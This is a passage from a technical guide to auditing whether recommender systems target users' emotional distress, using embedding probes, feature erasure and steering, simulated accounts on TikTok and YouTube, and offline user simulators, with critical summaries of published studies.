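A null result means that, for the sessions and model version tested, the real changes moved the offers no more than the placebos did. The strength of this evidence depends partly on the size of the test. With one run per session, 1,000 sessions are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points, by the formula used earlier for logs. Unlike a log, a recommender can easily be run again. A hundred runs of each session would reduce the detectable difference to about half a point for those sessions, but the auditor would still need many different users to draw conclusions about other sessions.

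The average effect can also be zero because effects in different subgroups cancel out. For example, the recommender might show more credit offers to distressed users on low incomes and fewer to wealthier distressed users. Morosini and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the age, gender or location shown by 1,120 automated accounts on the social network X. Most effects were close to zero when averaged over 14 types of user. Within the types, however, about twice as many effects were significant as would be expected by chance, and they went in different directions. An auditor should therefore choose a few subgroups in advance and report the results for each.

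Editing the inferred-state features sometimes leaves the offers unchanged because the recommender would show them to any user. *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* suggests that very popular items may be recommended whatever the user's history. If the shop shows a credit offer to everyone, no edit will change that offer, and the shop is not targeting distress at that moment. But if the credit offer ranks first only because of a temporary campaign, the recommender may respond to distress again when the campaign ends, so the auditor should repeat the test with that offer removed from the candidates.

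A null result is hardest to interpret when the auditor has left some trace of the user's emotional state available to the recommender. The classifier check makes this less likely for the inputs the auditor can see, but nobody can tell by reading a user embedding whether it still encodes last week's distress.

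## Testing whether user embeddings encode emotional state

An auditor can test whether user embeddings encode distress by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from an embedding. If the probe can tell distressed users from calm ones, that information is available to the recommender when it picks an offer, though the recommender may not use it.

### How to run a probe

Labels are hard to obtain, but suppose that 2,000 users of the shopping app agree to report every week, for twelve weeks, whether they feel distressed. The auditor saves each user's embedding at the time of each report and fits a logistic regression to part of the data:

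P(distressed | e) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here e is the embedding, and the weights w and the constant b are learned in training. The weights define a direction, and the further an embedding lies along it, the higher the predicted probability of distress.

The auditor then scores the probe on the rest of the data, preferably by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of distressed cases and the share of calm cases that the probe gets right. Plain accuracy can be misleading. If only 10% of the reports mention distress, a probe that always predicts "calm" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

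The auditor should compare the probe's score with two baselines. For the first, the auditor shuffles the labels at random, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. The resulting scores should scatter around 50%, and their spread shows how high a score can get by chance. If they are consistently above 50%, information has leaked from the test data into training. For the second, the auditor trains a probe on a few simple counts, such as the number of sessions and purchases that week. If this probe does as well as the one trained on the embeddings, there is no evidence that the embeddings hold anything more specific to distress than heavy use.

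### Telling a state from a trait

No user's data must appear in both the training data and the test data. A person's embedding changes little from week to week, so a probe trained on someone's March data can do well on their April data by identifying them and predicting their usual answer. The test weeks should also come after the training weeks. Mood and shopping both vary with the season, so a probe tested on the same weeks it was trained on might only have learned to detect the run-up to Christmas. The auditor could therefore train the probe on weeks 1 to 8 from some users and test it on weeks 9 to 12 from the others.

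Even a probe that works on new users and in later months may still be detecting a lasting trait rather than a current emotional state. Suppose 30% of users have chronic money troubles and are distressed in 80% of weeks, while the rest are distressed in 10%. A probe that identifies the chronic group perfectly, but has no information about the current week, correctly classifies 77% of distressed weeks and 91% of calm weeks. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, including on new users and in later months.

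To isolate the passing state, the auditor can take a distressed week and a calm week from the same test user and check which one the probe scores higher. A probe that detects only the trait will be right half the time. The auditor can also shuffle each user's labels among that user's weeks and retrain the probe. Shuffling removes the timing of the distress but keeps the trait, so a probe that detects only the trait would still score 84%. Only a higher score with the real labels than with the shuffled ones is evidence that the embedding encodes a state.

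### What probes have recovered

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, tested what an attacker could learn from user embeddings. They trained three common types of recommender on public records of the films people rated or the music they played. They then trained a small neural network to predict gender and age group from the embeddings of 80% of the users, and tested it on the other 20%. The ranges in the table cover the three recommenders.

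| Data | Users | Gender (chance 50%) | Age group (chance 33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M, films | 6,040 | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| LFM-2B, music | 19,972 | 62–68% | 33–34% |
| Last.fm-360K, music | 130,046 | 71–73% | 54–58% |

On the MovieLens data, a single-layer probe did almost as well as the two-layer network (74.9% against 75.4% for gender). So a recommender can encode personal attributes it was not given, and a simple probe can recover them. But gender and age group don't change from week to week, and the test had no split by time, so the results are not evidence about temporary states.

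*Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) tested whether a simulated attacker could identify a film or book from the embedding a language model made of its description. It did not try to recover any attribute of a user. The attacker embedded 1,000 known titles with the same language model and ranked them by similarity to the target. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right title always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Across six language models, it was between 0.78 and 0.92 for films and between 0.45 and 0.69 for books. When the embedded text included the title, the scores rose to between 0.95 and 1.00 for films and between 0.73 and 0.95 for books. Embeddings of the books someone has read can therefore reveal that they have been reading about bereavement, even though a person can't interpret the numbers.

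### Listening histories and depression risk

Research on music gives some idea of how strong the traces of low mood might be. In *Lyrically Speaking*, Chowdary, Singh and colleagues (2024) analysed six months of listening by 541 users of the music site Last.fm who had filled in a questionnaire on psychological distress. They compared 142 people with high scores, whom they considered at risk of depression, with 193 who had low scores, and left out those in between. They used a language model to sort each person's 100 most-played songs by the mood of the lyrics.

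The at-risk group played more songs with sad lyrics (p = 0.02), and more with themes of denial, blame and self-reference. The difference in sad lyrics is small. A randomly chosen at-risk listener has a higher share of sad songs than a randomly chosen low-risk listener about 57% of the time (calculated from the published test statistic), where 50% would mean no difference. The evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers tested four moods and eight themes. Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all twelve tests leaves none of the differences significant at the 5% level.

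Chowdary and colleagues also describe earlier work on the same listeners, which found that those at risk repeated songs more and listened to sad music for longer stretches. An embedding might combine many such weak signals into a stronger one. However, the data set has only one questionnaire score per person for six months of listening, so it cannot distinguish a bad week from a lasting tendency.

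None of these studies probed a deployed recommender, and none tried to detect momentary distress. There may be no published probe that does both.

### Encoded or used

If a probe can predict users' distress from their embeddings, the embeddings encode distress. This doesn't show that the recommender uses that information to choose offers. The embeddings may encode distress only because it correlates with something else the recommender uses, such as how late a person tends to watch films.

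A powerful probe may infer distress even when the recommender does not. For example, if the embedding preserves the times of recent purchases, a large neural network could learn to infer distress from them. A linear probe like the logistic regression is preferable because it is less able to do this. The auditor can also run the same probe on embeddings from an untrained copy of the recommender with random weights. If it scores just as well there, the recommender's training has not made distress easier to detect.

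The distinction between encoded and used is easiest to see in a recommender that scores each offer by the dot product of the user's embedding and the offer's embedding v. The lead of the credit offer over the discount is then

lead = e · (v_credit − v_discount)

The auditor scales w to length 1 and moves the user's embedding along it to c, the average position of calm users:

e′ = e − (w · e − c) w

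The lead changes by

−(w · e − c) × [w · (v_credit − v_discount)]

If the term in square brackets is zero, the two offers keep their order, however well the probe predicts distress. If the term is 0.4, and the average position along w is 0.5 for calm users but 2 for a distressed user, the credit offer's lead over the discount falls by 0.4 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.6. A credit offer that was ahead by 0.3 would then rank below the discount.

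### Erasing the distress direction

Most large recommenders pass the embedding through further neural networks, so the auditor has to edit the embeddings and re-run the whole system, including candidate selection. To erase the direction w, the auditor moves every user's embedding to the same position along it. The auditor then trains a new linear probe on the edited embeddings. If the probe beats chance, the auditor erases its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance.

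As with changes to the input features, the test needs a placebo. The auditor can erase the same number of randomly chosen directions along which the embeddings vary about as much. Invented results for the flagged sessions might look like this, with both probes scored on pairs of weeks from the same user:

| Erased | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Credit share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 65% | 80% |
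| Random directions | 64% | 65% | 78% |
| Distress directions | 50% | 59% | 66% |

Erasing the distress directions reduces credit offers by 12 points more than the placebo does, which is evidence that the recommender uses them. But the non-linear probe still scores 59%, so some of the remaining credit offers may also depend on distress.

Feng and colleagues' results show that a single probe can be misleading after an attempt at erasure. One method they tested was adversarial training, in which the recommender is trained to make a classifier fail at predicting the attribute. On the MovieLens data, a single-layer probe then scored only 52% for gender, but a three-layer probe scored 64%. On Last.fm-360K, adversarial training raised the score for gender from 72% to 98% for one of the recommenders. Feng and colleagues criticise the method as unstable, which may explain the increase.

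Erasure can also remove too much. Feng and colleagues compared four methods of hiding gender, age and similar attributes, all more drastic than erasing a few directions from the embeddings. On average, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 6% with their own method, 9% and 15% with two others, and 59% when they added noise to the embeddings. If an auditor's edit reduced ranking quality that much, the offers would change for reasons unrelated to distress.

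The probe's direction may also partly encode a correlated trait such as income, so erasing it could reduce credit offers by removing information about income rather than distress. To reduce this risk, the auditor can again compare users with themselves. For each user, the auditor subtracts the average embedding in calm weeks from the average in distressed weeks, then uses the mean of these differences over all users as the direction to erase. A probe for income should then score about as well after the erasure as before.

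A null result doesn't rule out that the recommender responds to distress, because the hour and the session length may go straight into the ranking model without passing through the user embedding. The auditor should therefore also erase the direction and change those inputs in the same run.

### Steering single features

A direction that predicts distress may mix several things, such as insomnia, overspending and sad music. A sparse autoencoder is a network that tries to separate them by rewriting each embedding as a combination of a few features:

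e ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature for this user. Training requires no labels and favours accurate reconstructions in which most strengths are at or near zero. The features often match recognisable concepts. The auditor can steer the recommender by changing one strength, rebuilding the embedding and re-running the ranking.

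*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) found features for genres, decades and popularity in recommenders trained only on records of who watched or played what. In one film recommender, the 50 films that most strongly activated the horror feature were all horror films, but only 26 of the top 50 for the crime feature were labelled as crime. When the researchers strengthened one feature in Bob Dylan's embedding, he entered the top 30 recommendations of people who mainly listened to metal, pop or electronic music.

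For distress, the most useful model is probably the method of Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026), in *From Insight to Intervention*, because it includes controls. They wanted to know which features made a recommender favour popular items. They invented users who had interacted only with the most popular tenth of items, and others who had interacted only with the least popular tenth. For each feature they then calculated

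d = (mean strength for popular − mean strength for unpopular) / typical spread

and weakened the features with high positive values while strengthening those with large negative ones. On the MovieLens data, 57% of films then appeared in at least five recommendation lists. When the researchers made the same changes to randomly chosen features, or added random noise to the right ones, the figure was about 47%. The advantage was also clear for beer reviews, but on restaurant data from Yelp it was only about two percentage points, and with one setting the random features did slightly better.

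An auditor could compare real users' distressed weeks with the same users' calm weeks, instead of comparing two kinds of invented user. The random features would again serve as a placebo, and the auditor would measure the share of credit offers.

Features can be recognisable and still have little influence. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter, 2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on item embeddings from Amazon Fashion data and found that 6 of its 50 features responded to women's clothing. In a test on 50 users, multiplying the strengths of these features by 1.5 raised the share of women's items in the recommendations from 53% to 54%, and multiplying them by 0.5 lowered it to 52%. About 97% of the recommended items stayed the same. The paper presents this as causal evidence that the features matter, but the result also shows that a recommender can encode information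 and barely use it, at least through those six features. The paper does not report a test with random features, so a shift of one point is hard to interpret.

A weak effect can also result from a poor autoencoder. Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026), in *From Knots to Knobs*, inserted sparse autoencoders into two types of recommender. In ELSA, 32 active features preserved 95% of the original accuracy on a film data set, and strengthening the feature for a theme led to more recommendations of films on that theme. In MultVAE, the same method of matching features to themes failed completely because many themes shared the same feature. Arviv and colleagues found that rankings from the rebuilt embeddings were a poor match for the original rankings unless they trained the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions. Before interpreting a null result, an auditor should check that the rebuilt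 embeddings produce nearly the same offers as the originals, and that steering works for some known concept, such as a preference for garden furniture.

### The privacy cost of a distress detector

To train a probe, the auditor needs a record of which users were distressed and when. Strümke and colleagues consider this kind of data set too dangerous to create. The trained probe is also a distress detector. A company that obtained its weights could easily score every user's distress and give its recommender those scores, which are the kind of signal the auditor was looking for.

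The test also puts users who never consented at risk, because a probe that works on the participants will work on them too. Feng and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the attributes of only 40% of users could infer those of the rest effectively.

A detector can do harm even if it is inaccurate. Suppose 5% of users are distressed in a given week, and the probe correctly classifies 70% of distressed users and 70% of calm users. It would flag 32% of users, and only about one in nine of them would be distressed. These flags would be useless for offering individual help, but the company would hold a sensitive label, usually false, for almost a third of its customers.

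Removing users' names from embeddings before giving them to an outside auditor does not make the data anonymous. In another experiment on film data, Beková and Alves gave a simulated attacker a few of a person's ratings and a table of all users' ratings that identified films only by their embeddings. The attacker's ability to find the person's full history rose quickly with the number of known ratings. Removing names and titles from the film descriptions before embedding them protected people against an attacker who had only a list of titles, but not against one who also had plot summaries. It also made the recommendations worse.

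It is safer for the auditor to run the probe on the company's own servers under supervision, take away only the aggregate scores, and delete the labels and the weights afterwards. The auditor could also avoid real labels by inventing distressed and calm histories, much as Ahmadov and Mansoury invented users with extreme tastes. This exposes nobody, but if the distressed histories consist of late-night loan searches, the features the auditor finds may respond to those searches and miss people whose distress looks different.

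## Running simulated accounts on live platforms

Unlike probing embeddings, running simulated accounts doesn't require the company's cooperation, because anyone can open an account. A script or an AI model operates each account on the live platform. The auditor makes some accounts behave as a distressed person might and others behave calmly, then compares what the platform shows them. Researchers call this a sock puppet audit, and *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) presents it as a way to study algorithms whose code and data are closed to the public.

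### Setting up the comparison

To audit the shopping app, an outsider could

1. open 40 new accounts with the same stated age and region, each with its own device profile and internet connection;
2. give them all the same two weeks of ordinary shopping;
3. pick 20 at random to spend a week on a distressed script, with long sessions after midnight and searches about debt, while the other 20 follow a calm script;
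4. have every account put the same items in its basket at the same hour, and record the offer at checkout.

Randomly assigning accounts to scripts prevents accidental differences between accounts, such as an internet address with a history of suspicious activity, from correlating with the scripts. Using an identical basket matters because a page about debt might show different offers from a page about shoes, regardless of the user's emotional state. A third group could follow a placebo script that simulates a sudden interest in an emotionally neutral topic, such as garden furniture.

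Accounts also must not affect each other. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube run from Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once, in an isolated browser, so that nothing carried over between runs.

Accounts that behave identically still get different recommendations. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (Habib and Nithyanand, 2025), pairs of accounts trained on the same 25 videos received recommendations with an average similarity of only about 0.4, on a scale where identical lists score 1. Early differences can also grow, because an account that happens to get a sad video on the first day has more chances to watch another. The unit of analysis is therefore the account rather than the video. If 5% of the variation in content is between identically treated accounts, 300 videos from one account provide about as much information as 19 independent videos.

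To test whether the groups differ, the auditor can calculate one average per account, then compare the observed difference between the groups with the difference under every possible random assignment. Ten accounts can form two groups of five in 252 ways. If all five distressed accounts see more credit offers than all five calm ones, the two-sided p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With three accounts per group, the p-value can't fall below 10%, however many videos the accounts watch.

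Detecting small gaps takes many accounts. If 40% of checkouts show credit and each account checks out once, the smallest gap that 20 accounts per group can detect is about 43 percentage points, using the earlier formula for logs. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 380 accounts per group, though repeated checkouts would reduce that somewhat. Large audits are possible. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues ran 100,000 simulated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*. The audits of emotional content described below were much smaller.

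### Distress and help-seeking on TikTok

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, tested whether TikTok distinguishes people who express distress from people who look for help. They ran 30 new accounts with US internet addresses from 1 to 7 January 2026. On the first day, half of the accounts searched for phrases such as "I feel depressed and lonely", and the other half searched for phrases such as "depression help". Each account watched 14 videos from the results.

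The accounts then scrolled through 40 videos a day on TikTok's "For You" page. A language model took about seven seconds to classify each video as related to mental health or not. Engaged accounts watched mental-health videos for another 25 seconds and skipped the rest, while avoidant accounts did the opposite. Passive accounts watched every video for six to eight seconds. There were six conditions, with five accounts in each. No account liked or followed anything.

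The accounts recorded 8,727 videos. The researchers then used the model to label mental-health videos as potentially supportive or harmful. The harmful category included content about suicide and self-harm, misinformation, baseless self-diagnosis and "toxic positivity", which dismisses real distress.

| Behaviour | First-day searches | Mental-health videos | Potentially harmful videos |
|---|---|---|---|
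| Engaged | Distress | 45.3% | 27.2% |
| Engaged | Help | 45.4% | 17.8% |
| Passive | Distress | 20.2% | 18.9% |
| Passive | Help | 16.3% | 13.0% |
| Avoidant | Distress | 12.6% | 11.7% |
| Avoidant | Help | 10.9% | 8.8% |

An account's viewing affected its feed far more than its earlier searches did. Engaged accounts saw over 30 points more mental-health content than avoidant ones. This difference remains significant even if each account's seven days count as a single observation. The feeds started out alike but diverged on the second day.

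The wording of the searches did not affect how much mental-health content engaged accounts saw. It may have affected which kinds they saw, since potentially harmful videos were about a third less common after searches for help. Jamie and colleagues still conclude that TikTok treats the two search intents as broadly equivalent, because harmful videos kept appearing after both kinds of search.

It's hard to tell how reliable the 9.4-point difference in harmful videos is. The published standard deviations describe the 35 daily sessions per condition, not the five accounts. The 95% interval would be about 5 to 14 points if the sessions were independent, but −4 to 23 if each account's week counted as one observation. The difference is in the same direction in all three styles and averages 6 points, with an interval of about 0 to 12, again counting each account's week as one observation. But the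 percentages include videos from the first day's search results, which could account for up to nearly 5 points.

The paper also reports that, on the "For You" page alone, potentially harmful videos made up 41.9% of what engaged accounts saw after distress searches and 42.9% after help searches, so searching for help did not lower the share. These figures are inconsistent with the table, because about 95% of recorded videos came from that page. The audit therefore shows that TikTok did not adjust the amount of mental-health content to the user's intent, but it leaves open whether the mix of that content changed. Even a real change would not prove that TikTok recognised a wish for help, because the two groups had also watched different videos on the first day.

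Jamie and colleagues found that 11–13% of the videos shown to avoidant accounts were labelled as mental-health content, and they believe this shows that a single search has a lasting effect on the feed. However, every account in the study had searched for mental-health content, so there is no ordinary feed for comparison. The labels are also unreliable. When a person checked 100 videos, only 63% of those the model had labelled as mental-health content were labelled correctly. If a model wrongly labelled one ordinary video in ten, it would put the share of mental-health content at 10% even in a feed that had none.

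### Emotional preferences on YouTube

Habib and Nithyanand ran seven groups of simulated YouTube accounts, six of which selected videos by their language. After each video, an account in these six groups retrieved the 20 "Up Next" recommendations, scored their transcripts, and played the video with the highest score. Five of the groups each scored transcripts for one feature: anger, grievance, group identity ("we" and "they"), negative sentiment or positive sentiment. The sixth used the letter h, a meaningless preference, and the seventh was a control group that selected videos at random. The accounts started from videos about news, fitness or gaming, or from random videos, and continued for about 100 steps. All seven groups used the same starting videos, so differences between starting points could not favour one group.

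The researchers made three comparisons. First, they compared the recommendations along each account's own path with those of the control accounts. Second, they requested recommendations for the same videos without signing in, which removes the account's history. Third, they periodically requested recommendations for the same fixed set of test videos from every account. For each comparison, the table gives the range of differences in average score across the kinds of starting or test video.

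| Preference | Own path, compared with random choice | Signed in, compared with signed out | Fixed test videos, compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | +90% to +271% | −9% to −6% | +6% to +14% |
| Grievance | +60% to +163% | −10% to +12% | −5% to +6% |
| Group identity | +55% to +84% | −8% to −5% | +10% to +15% |
| Negative sentiment | +24% to +77% | −5% to +4% | +6% to +12% |
| Positive sentiment | +4% to +49% | −9% to 0% | −5% to +13% |
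| Letter h | +20% to +32% | −5% to −1% | +2% |

The large figures in the first column mostly reflect the video being watched. An account that always picks the angriest video is watching something angry each time YouTube generates a list of recommendations, and a signed-out visitor watching the same video gets slightly angrier recommendations than the account does. Habib and Nithyanand had expected personal history to strengthen the effect. They suggest that YouTube may use that history partly to add variety.

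The last column isolates the effect of the history, because every account requested recommendations for the same videos. Nine of the 15 differences for emotional preferences are statistically significant, but for anger only the difference for news videos is. This comparison corresponds to the identical basket in the shopping audit, and it suggests that YouTube's profile of a user modestly reflects their emotional preferences. An auditor should also consider the response to the current video. If someone in distress chooses sad videos and is then recommended more of them, the current session is a proxy for their emotional state, even if their profile has no effect.

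The videos also matched the account's preference more closely further along the path. For anger, the gap from the control group rose from about 0.9 to 1.4 units on a standardised scale over 100 steps. Habib and Nithyanand can't tell whether YouTube inferred the preference with more confidence or the accounts had more chances to find a matching video. The growth was fastest for positive sentiment, although the paper's title is about negative emotions.

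The study is an unfinished preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Some of its numbers are still placeholders, and it gives the number of starting videos per category as both 8 and 10. Among accounts that started from random videos, the meaningless preference had as large an effect as anger when measured in standard deviations (0.48 for both). Picking videos by any textual feature may lead an account into a niche where that feature is common, so part of the anger result could reflect the topics that angry videos cover.

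A taste that stays the same for 100 videos is also more like a trait than a temporary state. To imitate a state, an account would have to act calm, then angry, then calm again.

### Counterfactual bots

Simulated accounts that choose by an invented rule cannot show how much of a real person's feed comes from the recommender rather than the person's own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, developed a way to separate the two for political videos. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 had heavy far-right viewing.

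For each history, four accounts first watched the same 60 videos as the real person. One account went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped copying and followed a fixed rule, taking the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The user's part is then

user's preference = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following account watched

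A negative difference would mean that the recommender led to more partisan videos than the person chose. The difference was close to zero for centrists. It was positive for far-right viewers, so accounts that relied on recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than those viewers had chosen. It grew by 0.002 to 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so thirty such videos would add roughly one standard deviation of the partisanship scores (0.08).

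In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. The sidebar recommendations became indistinguishable from a centrist's within about 30 videos, regardless of the length of the far-right history. The homepage adjusted more slowly, especially after the longer history, and was still recommending a few far-right videos 90 videos after the switch.

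These results come from YouTube on desktop computers in early 2023, after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019 to reduce borderline content. The accounts also played several months' worth of videos in two or three days, which may have affected the recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues reused their accounts after deleting the watch history and found no trace of earlier topics in the first recommendations.

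The same split could work for mood if volunteers shared their viewing histories along with weekly mood reports. The auditor would copy a volunteer's history up to the middle of a low week into two accounts. One would continue to copy the volunteer, and the other would take the top recommendation every time. A third account would copy the same person's history up to the middle of a calm week, then also take the top recommendations. Suppose sad videos make up 40% of what the first account goes on to watch, 30% for the second and 12% for the third. Then

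user's own choices in the low week: 40 − 30 = 10 points

recommender's response to the low week: 30 − 12 = 18 points

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' main experiment measures only the first quantity, so it doesn't test for targeting that depends on a user's emotional state, which concerns the second. A real audit would need many volunteers and several accounts for each history. It would also need placebo histories that end in an unusual but cheerful week, such as a holiday. In an online shop, the auditor would measure credit offers instead of sad videos.

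The switching experiment could show how long the recommender's response lasts. If the extra sad videos disappear after 30 calm ones, the recommender is responding to something temporary, but if they persist for months, the platform is effectively treating a week of low mood as a lasting trait.

### Searching for the behaviour that triggers an offer

In all of these designs, the auditor must decide in advance how the accounts behave. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) proposes using reinforcement learning to search for the behaviour that draws out a given kind of content. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the highest rewards.

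The program scores each video from 0 to 1 for how closely it matches a topic and how negative it is. It then skips, watches, likes, bookmarks or reposts the video, and gets a reward that depends on how close the next video comes to the target:

reward = 1 − distance from target / √2

If the target is (1, 1), a very sad video squarely about eating disorders, a video about dieting that scores (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.5, and one that scores (0.8, 0.8) earns 0.8. The program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a after a video with scores s. After each step it updates the estimate:

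Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [reward + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next video's scores, α controls how fast the program learns, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The maximum is over the actions a′ available next. A program trained this way might learn, for example, that bookmarking one dieting video brings up more eating-disorder content than liking five.

Le and colleagues used a fixed rule instead of this learning process for their live TikTok accounts. The accounts liked a video if a classifier was sufficiently confident that it matched the target and skipped it otherwise. The learning process would have needed thousands of videos for every setting, at least eight hours per thousand, and TikTok's bot detection sometimes stopped the researchers from watching more.

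Le and colleagues ran eight experiments on TikTok. An account that liked pet videos was shown about three times as many of them as a control account that skipped everything. Liking sad videos regardless of topic made no discernible difference, but liking sad videos about mental health doubled their number, and tripled it by the end of the run. The researchers infer that TikTok personalises by topic more than by mood. These results are only suggestive, because each experiment used one account and nobody knows how much two identical accounts would have differed.

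An auditor could adapt the method to offers by giving a reward whenever a credit offer appears. The auditor would have to limit the search to behaviour that real distressed users show, or it might find a sequence of clicks that no customer would make. Searching through many behaviours also tends to turn up some that coincide with offers only by chance, so the auditor should repeat the most successful ones on fresh accounts, alongside a placebo script. A successful search shows that certain behaviour can trigger the offer, but not how many people behave that way.

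### Performed distress

A simulated account follows a script of what the auditor believes distressed people do. Jamie and colleagues acknowledge that their four search phrases may not capture real intent. If a recommender has learned to respond to erratic typing or abandoned baskets, an account that only searches for sad phrases won't trigger the response. A null result is therefore weak evidence that offers don't depend on emotional state. A positive result is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the platform responds to the scripted behaviour, and the auditor needs other evidence that people in distress behave that way. Researchers can also study people directly. In *Communicating with Algorithms*, Hilbert, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) measured the flow of information between human emotions and YouTube's recommendations in both directions.

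New accounts also lack the history a recommender may need to detect a change in mood. It may identify a user's bad week mainly by its contrast with months of ordinary ones, and the TikTok accounts were only a week old when the study ended. Counterfactual bots partly solve this by copying a real user's viewing history, but they don't reproduce all the other data the platform holds about that user, such as location, contacts and payments.

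Platforms try to detect automated accounts. TikTok suspended one of Jamie and colleagues' accounts during the study, and Le and colleagues had to use new accounts by hand for two to four days before TikTok enabled features such as liking. If long night-time sessions make an account look automated, a platform will suspend more of the distressed accounts than the calm ones, and the remaining accounts in the two groups will no longer be comparable. The auditor should report suspensions for each group. A platform may also leave a suspected auditor's account running but show it different content, which is another way of gaming an audit.

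The main limitation for this subject is that these accounts recorded videos, not offers. Le and colleagues' program skipped every advertisement to avoid disturbing TikTok's advertising business. An account with no credit record, payment card or purchases may never qualify for the loan or personal price that a real customer would see, and an auditor may be unable to supply these things without deceiving a lender. Simulated accounts also can't show harm, such as missed payments, because no real customer is using them. Offline user simulators can include such outcomes, but they must run against a copy or model of the recommender.

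## User simulators with mood and compulsion built in

A user simulator is a computer model of users. An auditor connects it to a recommender offline, lets the two interact for as many sessions as needed, and records every offer and response along with the simulated user's emotional state, which real logs lack. Since no real person sees the offers, the auditor can also test policies that would be wrong to try on distressed people.

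### The parts of a simulator

To simulate the shopping app's customers, the auditor has to specify four things:

- a hidden state, such as whether the user is calm or distressed
- a rule for how offers change the state, for example that credit offers make distress last longer
- a rule for how the state changes responses, for example that distressed users accept credit more often
- the signals that leak to the recommender, such as late-night sessions, because the recommender never sees the state itself

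Ie, Hsu and colleagues (2019) developed RecSim at Google as a platform for writing simulators, and several research groups have built on it. *Optimized Recommender Systems with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists its components as models of the users, the items, how users choose, and how each interaction changes the user. In one RecSim scenario, "Choc vs. Kale", a recommender chooses between tempting items ("chocolate") and wholesome ones ("kale"). In *FedSlate*'s (2024) version, the hidden state is the user's satisfaction, which depends on how much kale they have had relative to chocolate. The recommender sees this satisfaction only with random noise added.

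The rule that changes the state is often a single line of arithmetic. In an example from *RecSim NG* (2021), a successor to RecSim, the user's interests move towards the item they consumed, and move further if the item was good:

new interests = old interests + λ × quality × (item − old interests)

Researchers usually write the rules for how simulated users change by hand. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) instead proposes learning from data how users change, although it still assumes a known rule for how they choose. In more recent simulators, a language model plays the user. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a survey, describes a design with two memories, one for what the user did and one for how it made them feel.

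### Measuring the exposure gap directly

Because the simulator records the user's state, the auditor can calculate the exposure gap by counting credit offers in distressed and calm sessions, without a proxy for distress or a probe. To test whether the state causes the gap, the auditor can save the simulation just before a session and run that session twice, once with the user calm and once distressed, with the same history and random draws. Any difference in the offers must then come from signals of the user's state that reached the recommender during that session. The gap over all sessions also includes the effect of earlier distress on the user's history.

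The result depends heavily on how much the simulator leaks about the user's emotional state. Suppose the recommender receives one signal that is right about the state with probability q. With the acceptance rates from the earlier conversion example, where users were distressed in 16% of sessions, a recommender that maximises conversions ignores the signal until q reaches about 72%. The exposure gap then jumps from zero to about 45 percentage points. An auditor who tested only q = 70% would find no targeting, so auditors should test many values and report the gap for each.

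A simulator can also include the effect of offers on later distress, which the off-policy estimate for a single session left out. Suppose that a calm user has a 4% chance of being distressed in the next session. A distressed user has a 20% chance of recovering after seeing a discount, but only 10% after seeing a credit offer. If the deployed policy shows credit in 80% of distressed sessions, the average chance of recovery is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. In the long run, the share of distressed sessions is

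4 / (4 + 12) = 25%

A state-blind policy that shows credit in 30% of sessions raises the chance of recovery to 17%, and the share of distressed sessions falls to 4 / (4 + 17) = 19%. These figures follow entirely from the invented recovery rates, which an auditor would have to justify with evidence about real people.

An auditor without a copy of the deployed recommender can train a substitute on the simulated users with the same objective, but that shows only what the objective tends to produce. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) did this for a simulated media service whose users had political preferences. The recommender learned to exploit its ability to polarise users. Retraining produced much the same policy each time, although other policies offered similar rewards without exploiting polarisation. The paper then plotted the learned policy for four new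 kinds of user over 10,000 episodes. An auditor could make the same plot for calm and distressed users.

### The economic addiction model

In the economic theory of addiction, consuming a good today makes it more rewarding tomorrow. The hidden state is a stock S, which builds up with use and decays over time. If C is consumption in a session and δ is the rate of decay,

next S = (1 − δ) × S + C

With a decay of 0.2 and one unit added per session, the stock rises from 1 to 1.8 to 2.44 and approaches C/δ = 5. If the user stops when it is near 5, it falls to about 4, 3.2 and 2.56, roughly halving every three sessions. With a decay of 0.01, it would take about 69 sessions to halve and would behave more like a lasting trait than a temporary state.

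The user's response depends on how rewarding, or useful, they find the session. A common formula for this utility is

u = aC − ½bC² + wCS

Here a is the initial appeal, b is how quickly the user has had enough, and w is how much past use adds to the appeal of present use. A user who ignores the future keeps consuming until a little more adds nothing, which happens at

C = (a + wS) / b

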